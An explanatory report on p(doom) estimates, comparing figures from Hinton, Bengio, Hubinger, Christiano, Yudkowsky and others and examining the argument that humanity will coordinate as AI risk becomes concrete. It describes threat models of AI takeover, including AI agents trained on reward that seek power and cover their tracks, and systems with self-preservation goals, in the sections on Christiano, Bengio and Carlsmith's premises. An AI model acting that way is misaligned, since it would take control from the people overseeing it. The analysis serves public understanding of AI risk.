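# P(doom) estimates and the expectation that the world will coordinate as AI risks become concrete

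## What p(doom) means and how an expected response enters it

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The number is nearly always a personal judgement, a degree of belief that nobody can check against an observed frequency. The term comes from the online forums of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who like to reason with explicit probabilities. A programmer named Tim Tyler apparently used it first, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. It spread to newspapers and company executives in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, when several prominent AI scientists began to warn the public about the technology.

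Published p(doom) estimates run from under 0.01% to above 99.9%. They differ partly because people disagree about how capable AI will become and whether engineers can give it goals that people can live with. People also disagree about whether governments, companies and the public would recognize that AI was dangerous and act soon enough. If two people have the same view of the technology, the one who expects an adequate response will give a lower estimate. This report uses "the response argument" to mean the hopeful view that people and states will coordinate well enough to avert catastrophe as AI risk becomes concrete.

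### Four things to settle before comparing numbers

Isaac King complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people use the term for different events. Some mean that AI kills us within five to ten years, and others that it does so within 80 to 200 years. Some mean that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), and others that we die soon after someone builds superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. King thought there were about ten more meanings. Most of the confusion goes away once a speaker specifies the outcome, the time horizon, the assumed conditions, and whether the number already accounts for what people will do to protect themselves.

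Two estimates can seem to disagree widely only because they refer to different outcomes. Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist, put the chance of a collapse of civilisation at 1 in 2 in a 2003 book about the twenty-first century. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6 in *The Precipice* (2020). Both figures cover all risks, including AI. But Ord explained in *We're all playing Russian roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020) that Rees was counting collapses from which people might recover, while he was not. Ord guessed, from talking to Rees, that Rees would put the chance of extinction at less than 1 in 6.

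In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes of AI: extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They count all but the last as a failure to survive. Many other writers would call the last one doom too, because it is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not anybody dies. A commenter on King's post described how these different definitions can cause a misunderstanding. One speaker says 90%, meaning that humanity loses control. The other says 5%, meaning that everyone dies, but privately thinks a loss of control is 95% likely and acceptable. They believe nearly the same thing but come away thinking that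 they strongly disagree. A comment on *Taboo P(doom)* adds that "the probability of doom" can also mean the probability that we are *already* doomed, whatever anyone does next.

Time horizons vary just as much. Cappelen and colleagues have in mind a few thousand years, while Ord has in mind a century. In episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, the last moment at which people could still have prevented it. For an asteroid, that is the last day on which a deflection mission could have worked, which may come long before the impact. On this convention, a catastrophe "this century" can include deaths in the next one.

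People quoting p(doom) figures most often mix them up when the figures assume different conditions. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of a 50% chance that somebody builds an AI more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 20% is a conditional estimate because it assumes that such an AI is built. Two people who agree completely may therefore give different figures, one saying "10%" and the other "20%, if we build it".

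Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 takes human countermeasures into account. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would say about 1 in 3 under business as usual, with people continuing to mostly ignore the risks. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably take out before pulling the trigger. He expected people to respond because the signs of these technologies' power would become impossible to ignore as they matured, and because near misses would wake people up. He made the lower figure his main one because a probability normally means one's best guess that something will happen, with everything taken into account, whereas "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that effort stays at today's level or that it keeps growing at today's rate. Ord admitted that the inclusive figure is also difficult to give, because it depends on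 whether people follow the advice of the person giving it.

Critics of p(doom) have focused most on this last point. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* objected that people treat the number like a constant of physics, when human behaviour can raise or lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, also dislikes the term. "You want action-conditional doom," he wrote in a thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, by which he meant the chance of catastrophe given a particular course of action. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Several commenters found that question no clearer. One asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, to 1% or to zero. Another thought it was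 reasonable to ask for somebody's probability of AI takeover. That seems right, provided that the answer states the conditions it assumes.

### The exchange between Lex Fridman and Sundar Pichai

In June 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, briefly made the response argument on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman described p(doom) as the probability that AGI and then superintelligence "might destroy all of human civilization". He put his own at about 10% and asked for Pichai's. Fridman set no time limit, and King says in a footnote to his post that Fridman apparently means the chance of AI killing us at any point.

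Pichai gave no number. He said he had always felt that people have to think actively about the risks of this technology and work very hard to harness it. Drawing on his experience of management, he said that a large organisation can achieve pretty much anything if you can align its incentives, but that humanity as a whole is very tough to organise in that way. He thought danger might make this easier, because if p(doom) really is high, then sooner or later "all of humanity is aligned" on preventing the catastrophe, and so makes more progress against it. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" and said that it made him optimistic. "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high," he said, but he had a lot of faith in humanity rising to meet the moment.

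Fridman liked this and restated it, saying that people do come together "as the threat becomes more concrete and real." He added that people should compare p(doom) with AI to p(doom) without it, since AI might save civilisation from other threats, and Pichai agreed.

(The sentence about underlying risk appears twice in the transcript. In the highlight at the top, the words "that doesn't mean" stand in front of it, which turns it into something close to a denial. The version in the body of the interview fits what follows much better, because a "but" introducing faith in humanity needs a high risk before it.)

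Pichai's remark sounds paradoxical because he uses one name for two quantities. If p(doom) means the all-things-considered probability, it already includes humanity's response, and a high value means that the response will probably fail, which would be an odd reason for optimism. His argument makes sense if the p(doom) that alarms everybody is the risk before people respond, and the p(doom) he is optimistic about is the risk that remains after they do.

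### Danger and response as two factors

With the two quantities separated, the argument becomes a short formula:

P(doom) = P(danger arises) × (1 − P(adequate response in time, given the danger))

"Danger arises" means that AI development reaches a state that would end in existential catastrophe if people made no special effort to stop it. If humanity would have survived without that effort, even by luck, then the danger did not arise in this sense. The response probability is conditional on the danger being real, so it concerns how people behave in the worlds where they need to act, rather than how easily they become alarmed in general.

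Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that the danger arises and a 75% chance that, if it does, the world responds adequately. Her p(doom) is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance that the danger arises, but no chance of an adequate response if it does. His p(doom) is 0.10 × 1, also 10%.

But they should react very differently to the news. If governments fail to agree on anything for a year and Ann's confidence in a response drops from 75% to 50%, her p(doom) doubles to 20%. Ben's stays the same because he never expected governments to respond. Each percentage point added to the chance of an adequate response takes 0.4 points off Ann's p(doom) and 0.1 points off Ben's, so she should value a treaty or a regulator four times as much as he does. If someone persuaded Ann that no response was coming, her p(doom) would rise to 40%. Yudkowsky has complained that "people with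 the same numbers may have wildly different models", as Ann and Ben do.

Ord's figures fit the same formula. Going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6 implies a response that succeeds half the time. These figures again cover all existential risks together, and the calculation simplifies by treating success as all-or-nothing. Ord suggested that in some sense the headline figure should be 1 in 3, since that is roughly how much risk people could eliminate if they organized and acted effectively.

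Pichai's claim goes further than the bare formula, because in his version the response gets more likely as the danger grows. Suppose this self-modulation is strong, so that the chance of an adequate response equals the chance of danger. Then a 10% danger gives a p(doom) of 9%, a 50% danger gives 25%, and a 90% danger gives 9% again. P(doom) peaks at 25%, where the threat is serious but not serious enough to unite everybody. But people respond to the danger they perceive. If they perceive only half of it, so that the chance of a response is half the chance of danger, a 90% danger gives a p(doom) of almost 50%, and more danger always means a higher p(doom). Nobody has measured the real curve, and these two are only illustrations, but they differ only in how well people's perception of the danger matches the actual risk.

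The split between danger and response also depends on the baseline, including whether the ordinary safety work that AI companies already do counts as part of the response or as part of the background against which danger arises. Moving it changes both factors but not their product. Cappelen and colleagues avoid some of this problem by dividing survival into four layers of protection: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They estimate each layer assuming that the earlier ones have failed. A ban is the clearest case of the world responding, but money and effort spent on the last two layers could also be a response.

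### Warning shots, adequate responses and lag

For the threat to become "concrete and real," as Fridman puts it, something has to happen to make it so. Such an event is usually called a warning shot, meaning a visible harmful or alarming event that falls short of catastrophe and shows that a larger danger is real. A topic page on the EA Forum instead reserves the term for global catastrophes that reduce existential risk by raising concern about future ones. It uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, even a persuasive book, and "fire alarm" for a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. The usual definition of a warning shot is broader and more useful for testing the response argument, because it includes alarming incidents that hurt few people or none.

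An adequate response is action strong, wide and early enough to prevent the catastrophe. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post from the summer of 2026, counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows, and gives an example of a response that would fall short. If attackers used AI to bring down part of a power grid, the post argues, the most likely reaction would be to buy more AI for defence. That might protect the grid, but it would do little about the risk from superintelligence and might make superintelligence arrive sooner. The post favours an immediate halt to frontier development, so its bar for "effective" is high. A reader who thinks mandatory testing and good monitoring would be enough will count many more responses as adequate, and will therefore give a higher probability of an adequate response from the same forecast of what governments will do.

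Response lag is the time between a clear warning and measures that reduce the danger. A response is in time only if the date of the warning plus the lag falls before the point of no return. With a warning in 2030 and a lag of six years, that point must come after 2036. The 2024 post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* stresses that the point of no return differs from extinction, and that humanity might cross it without noticing and even be happy for a while afterwards. Legislatures could therefore still be debating measures after it is too late for them to work.

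The single response probability in the formula covers a chain of events. A warning has to come early enough, people have to recognise it as a warning about AI, and they have to respond strongly enough before time runs out. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 51% chance. To reach Ann's 75%, each step needs about 91%. Governments could also act on argument alone, or through many small steps with no single dramatic event, a possibility the 2026 post on warning shots allows for at its end. Still, 75% is a lot to assume, and most people who quote a p(doom) never say what response probability they have assumed.

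This raises the questions of how good people's p(doom) estimates are and, if the danger is real, how likely people and states are to respond strongly enough and in time.

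## Numbers stated in public by researchers and executives

The best-known p(doom) figures come from interviews, podcasts and social media posts. The speaker usually has a few seconds to answer and is rarely asked which outcome or period the number covers. A few speakers have explained how they got their figure, usually in no more than a sentence or two.

### Where the familiar figures come from

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is known for putting P(doom) at 10–20%. He explained the figure in June 2024 in a discussion with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His own impression was that the risk was above 50%, but he lowered his estimate to take into account the opinions of people who thought it was lower. Deferring like this is reasonable if the others are about as well informed as he is. But his public figure is therefore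 partly a summary of what other researchers think, so anybody who averages it with those researchers' estimates will count their opinions twice.

Reporters have attached Hinton's range to different outcomes. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gives it as the chance that AI systems "will take over" and calls it a "wild guess". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* presents it as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within three decades. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Hinton gave CNN the range again in August 2026 and added that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

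A month later, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about a 10% chance of AI killing everybody within ten years. He called it "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, according to the economist and columnist Tim Harford in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). In the same interview, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton said that a figure of 1% would be silly. This is hard to reconcile with his previous remark, because ruling out 1% also takes some knowledge. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. If a 10% risk is spread over ten years instead of thirty, the yearly risk triples, but a reader who sees only "10%" will not notice the change.

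Hinton also told the BBC that states will eventually cooperate because they share an interest in stopping AI from replacing humans, but he wondered whether they would do it in time. Except for this doubt about timing, his argument is very close to Pichai's.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, came closest to explaining how he reached his estimate. He told Australia's ABC News in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent" for things turning out catastrophic. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. He then gave a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so he must have rounded down or allowed for something else, perhaps attacks that fail. By May 2026 his warning had become more specific. *AI godfather warns humanity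 risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes him as warning of extinction within ten years from machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

Executives tend to be vaguer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeats the figure without a time limit, and "really, really badly" could cover anything from a lasting dictatorship to extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind commit only to a probability above zero. Altman called it "big enough to take seriously" in October 2025, and Hassabis said in February 2024 that it was "worth researching really carefully". Both statements are consistent with a private estimate as low as 0.1% or as high as 40%.

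Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, is at the low end. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives his figure as below 0.01%, and he has said AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. More recently, Scribner reports, he said that any estimate is a wild guess, but that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That upper bound is much higher, since most people would think a nuclear war more likely than a deadly asteroid.

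Eliezer Yudkowsky is near the other end, at above 95% in a list that the journalist Amanda Shendruk compiled (*Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). The title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes explicit the condition that someone builds superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, gave 50% under the same condition in October 2026. He presented the figure as reflecting his own uncertainty, so it probably means that he cannot tell which way things would go.

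### Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he no longer believed that any single lab could safely build self-improving AI, however careful it was. His most quoted sentence, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces, described other people's beliefs and contained no probability. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

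Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of giving AI systems goals that people find acceptable), replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes a qualification from the same post that many readers missed, which is that Hubinger thought the risk from existing models was low and was worried about rapid advances and AI that improves itself. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

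Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was better, since more senior people had been making it since 2023. He points instead to the public support from Coxon's colleagues and to voters who had already turned against data centres. He also considers an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the size of the audience is no reason to change one's p(doom).

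The argument that the world will coordinate as AI risks become concrete assumes that people will become alarmed roughly in line with the danger. Sharma and Coxon gave much the same warning seven months apart, but Coxon reached about a hundred times as many people. Events may explain some of the difference. Harford suggests that a recent AI-driven hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had unsettled people, which would fit Fridman's idea of a threat becoming "more concrete and real". But if electricity prices and data centres explain much of the rest, public alarm is a rather noisy measure of the risk.

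Some accounts misreported the number. 凤凰网 credited it to Coxon, who had not given one. Shendruk wrote of a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us by 2030, apparently merging Hubinger's "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade". That shortens the period from ten years to about four, which more than doubles the implied annual risk. Axios noted that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab but means something different to everyone else. It compared the estimate to a head of safety at Boeing announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

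### Paul Christiano's warnings

In 2023, Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) nonetheless describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation the day after Coxon's post.

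Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the "all-things-considered" risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described the numbers as his subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. He argued that once AI can do all the work of AI research, better AI means more and better researchers, and he thought six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade or so. He added that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks.

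In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems with their own goals would be in control, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He said that many people might die, and that even if nobody did, human self-determination would end. If development went on as fast as possible, he thought a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He hoped the risk would be lower because governments might sharply slow development, but he said that even then it "remains exceptionally high". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

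A week later he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a private citizen (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He said that over the next year "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down. His view had changed partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

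It is hard to tell how far he had moved since September. "More like 10% than 1%" became "about 10%" in Constantin's headline, but the September figure of 4% also fits the original phrase if one compares ratios, since 10% is two and a half times 4% and 4% is four times 1%. The three-year figures are more informative. If a takeover is a coin flip at full speed, an overall risk of 15% would require him to think full speed at most 30% likely, and less than that if slowing down left some danger, as he plainly believed it would. So either his overall figure had risen well above 15%, or "exceptionally high" meant something lower than most of his listeners would have assumed.

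### Matching the questions

Placed side by side, the figures turn out to answer quite different questions.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition | Human response counted? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Unclear | None known | Unclear | September 2025 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI takeover; in some reports, extinction | Unclear; in some reports, 30 years | None known | Unclear | June 2024 and August 2026 |
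| Bengio | About 20% | Things turn out catastrophic | About a decade | None; includes the chance of human-level AI | Unclear | July 2023 |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | Unclear | September 2026 |
| Christiano | 15% | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | Apparently yes | September 2026 |
| Irving | 50% | AI catastrophe | Unclear | Someone builds superintelligence | Not a ban that prevents it | October 2026 |
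| Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Everyone dies | Unclear | In his book, someone builds superintelligence | Not a ban that prevents it | In a September 2026 list |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | Unclear | None known | Unclear | April 2024 |

Some estimates are closer than they look because they answer different questions. Irving thinks superintelligence would bring a 50% chance of catastrophe, while Christiano puts the risk for the coming year at "significantly more than" 10%. Christiano also thinks an industry at full speed has a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence within a year. Combined with Irving's 50%, that gives a risk of about 17% for the year if the catastrophe follows quickly, which fits Christiano's estimate. The two men may well hold nearly the same view. Patel's summary also supports this, since he reports that Christiano thinks no single current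 approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Hinton and Hubinger are also close, since Hinton found Hubinger's figure reasonable when the BBC put it to him and specified the outcome and the period.

Yudkowsky and Irving both assume that somebody builds superintelligence, but Irving's estimate of humanity's chance of surviving is at least ten times Yudkowsky's. A clearer question would not remove this difference, because they disagree about whether anyone could control such a system.

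LeCun's estimate, below 0.01%, is even further from the rest. If there were only a 10% chance of anybody ever building superintelligence, Irving's 50% would still give a p(doom) of 5%, five hundred times LeCun's ceiling. To get below 0.01%, one has to think that superintelligence is almost impossible or that people would almost certainly keep it under control. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes something like the first position in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. Someone who agrees with him has little reason to care how governments would respond to it.

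The table's column on human response has the fewest entries. Only Christiano's figure seems to include a response, and his coin flip shows roughly what he thinks would happen without it. The figures that assume superintelligence leave out the most obvious response, which is to stop anyone from building it. The pseudonymous developer of the speech website 15.ai is one of the few people to base a number entirely on human response. In a post on X two days after Coxon's, the developer put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, expecting that humanity would always find ways to intervene. Readers can at least dispute that reasoning, for instance by asking whether past interventions came in time.

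### Objections to stating a number

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, whereas weather forecasters have physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of aviation data. She argues that without data or an agreed method, readers can only trust the speaker's reputation. Jake Gold, a software engineer, makes a similar complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He says people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, assume it resembles an epidemiologist's estimate, even though Hubinger finished college in 2019 and no field has a record of predicting such events.

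These numbers are subjective judgments, and the people who state them mostly agree. Hinton calls his a gut feeling, and Christiano calls his a subjective belief. But a lack of data does not make the risk small. LeCun's figure is based on no more data than Hubinger's, yet it implies much more certainty. The same is true of the highest figures. Scribner's article reports the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, as 99.99%, while TechRadar's reports it as 99.999999%. The first means humanity has one chance in ten thousand and the second means one in a hundred million, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could support one over the other.

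Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a probability. But words alone hide disagreement, since someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 95% can both say that AI could kill us all. Christiano's "high risk" could have meant 15% or 50% until he mentioned the coin flip. Gold had a definite claim to attack only because Hubinger had given a figure, an outcome and a deadline.

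Harford makes a subtler objection, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that expert forecasters are often too vague to be held to account. Tetlock's remedy was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger's post meets this standard better than most commentary, but waiting doesn't help when the event is the death of everyone. Harford also suspects that many forecasts serve as small talk or bids for attention. He prefers a project of Tetlock's in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing losses of various sizes, starting with a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and the results may help them judge the forecasts of larger ones. Those forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

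Critics have also described p(doom) as a way of showing that one belongs among the people who have thought hard about AI risk. Shendruk heads her list "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". On their book's website (If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*), Yudkowsky and Soares complain of people "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties". The mathematician Timothy Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position in some circles (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). If people drift towards numbers that their friends find respectable, agreement within a circle is weak evidence for those numbers. Social comfort can also lead people to avoid the subject, as Gowers admits he had done, partly for fear of the moral responsibilities he might have to face.

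The accusation of salesmanship was loudest in September 2026, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Axios reports that critics also accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. The charge of salesmanship is weak against Coxon. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his post attacked OpenAI as well. Christiano wrote in the comments under his own statement that he has no OpenAI equity, and Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely.

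Hubinger and Amodei, who stayed at Anthropic, cannot make the same defence. Axios reporters partly supported them, saying they had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. That is decent evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that 10% or 25% is the right number. LeCun also has a commercial interest, as the founder of AMI Labs, and nobody can settle the question by working out who profits from each answer.

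Gowers describes the debate as layers, with the objections that first come to mind at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and then the replies to those. He thinks people who dismiss the risk should at least know the second layer. He is too uncertain to urge any particular view on his readers, but he calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. That calculation needs only the size of the reduction, which is no easier to measure than p(doom) itself. However, someone who has set out the steps of the argument can at least say which step the mathematicians' work would change.

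## Estimates built step by step from an argument

A researcher can estimate p(doom) by splitting the path to catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. Readers who dislike the result can then look for the step they disagree with. The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The paper sets out six premises that together amount to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and puts the chance that all six are true at about 5%.

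He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then. He also considered only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power because their objectives are flawed. His estimate excludes, for example, a dictator using an obedient AI to enslave everybody, so it covers less than most people mean by p(doom).

### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it could do with power over people. These are the premises, with his 2021 probability for each, given the ones before it:

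1. Timelines (65%). By 2070, building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. Carlsmith took this from his own forecast and his colleagues' research, and invited readers to substitute their own number.
2. Incentives (80%). People have strong incentives to build them. The other 20% is mainly for the possibility that collections of narrower systems, none of which plans in this sense, do the valuable work just as well.
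3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy. He expected perfect behaviour to be very hard to achieve, but thought that training and testing might remove most of the dangerous tendencies.
4. High-impact failures (65%). Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
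5. Disempowerment (40%). This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%). That loss is an existential catastrophe. He had not thought about this one very much.

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't quite fit the premises, such as by systems that someone releases by accident. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

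In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, but modest increases in several of them can double their product. For example, raising timelines and high-impact failures from 65% to 75% each, incentives from 80% to 92%, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 46% each gives 10.4%.

Some of Carlsmith's probabilities are also out of date. Companies now compete to build AI agents that plan, and Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year. Raising the premises about timelines and incentives to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers would give a total of 9.9%.

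### Where people get to correct their mistakes

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean people noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it. He accounts for correction mostly in the disempowerment premise, which concerns whether people can contain systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, and a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Carlsmith thought the world might respond effectively at that point, but he was far from certain.

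A reader who accepts all the other estimates but shares Pichai's faith in humanity might put disempowerment at 10%, which lowers the total to 1.3%. A reader who expects people to handle the risks badly might put it at 80%, which gives a total of 10.3%. The totals differ by a factor of eight, even though both readers make the same assumptions about the technology.

Even that understates how much depends on the response, because correction enters earlier as well. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, so the high-impact failures premise already requires that people have not responded to them adequately. With high-impact failures at 30% and disempowerment at 10%, the total is 0.6%. With 90% and 80%, it is 14%. (Some human caution also sits in the alignment-difficulty premise, since regulation, liability and fear of a public backlash make a doubtful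 system less attractive to deploy.)

If both high-impact failures and disempowerment were certain, the total would be 19.8%, which is roughly the danger in the two-factor formula from the first section. With Carlsmith's actual numbers for those two steps, the total is 5.1%. He therefore gave about a 74% chance that something would stop the danger from becoming a catastrophe, almost the same as the imaginary Ann's 75%. The 74% slightly overstates the human response, because he also allowed that the systems might have limited abilities or plan over too short a period to do so much harm.

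### The risk with and without a response

Ord gave both figures, 1 in 3 under business as usual and 1 in 6 with the response he expected. He thought an even better response might be possible, with just enough time to remove the remaining risk as well if people really tried.

In a later update, Ord uses climate change to distinguish two ways a risk estimate can fall. People can reduce the risk itself, as they have by keeping emissions below business-as-usual levels. They can also learn that the risk was always smaller than they thought, as scientists did when they found evidence that temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared.

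The same distinction matters for AI. If p(doom) estimates fell by half over the next five years, the fall would support the response argument only if people had brought it about themselves. The fall might instead come from a discovery that AI systems are easy to align. That would lower Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how governments behave in an emergency.

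Christiano published a breakdown in 2023 that works by addition. He considered several bad outcomes and estimated how much each contributed. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces his figures:

| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% takeover by AI that people build; 7% takeover by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
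| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy |

By "powerful" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. Any of the three figures, 20%, 22% or 46%, could correctly have been reported as his p(doom) at the time. The figures for takeover and for mass death are nearly equal, but most of the scenarios they cover involve only one of the two outcomes. Nine of the 20 percentage points for mass death involve no takeover, and in many of the takeovers he imagined, most people survive at least the first ten years.

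AI takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points. The other 24 come from people fighting wars with new weapons, building a dystopia or losing their minds during a period of very fast change. Pichai's picture of all humanity uniting against a threat fits a hostile AI fairly well but fits a war badly, because in a war the threat comes from other people.

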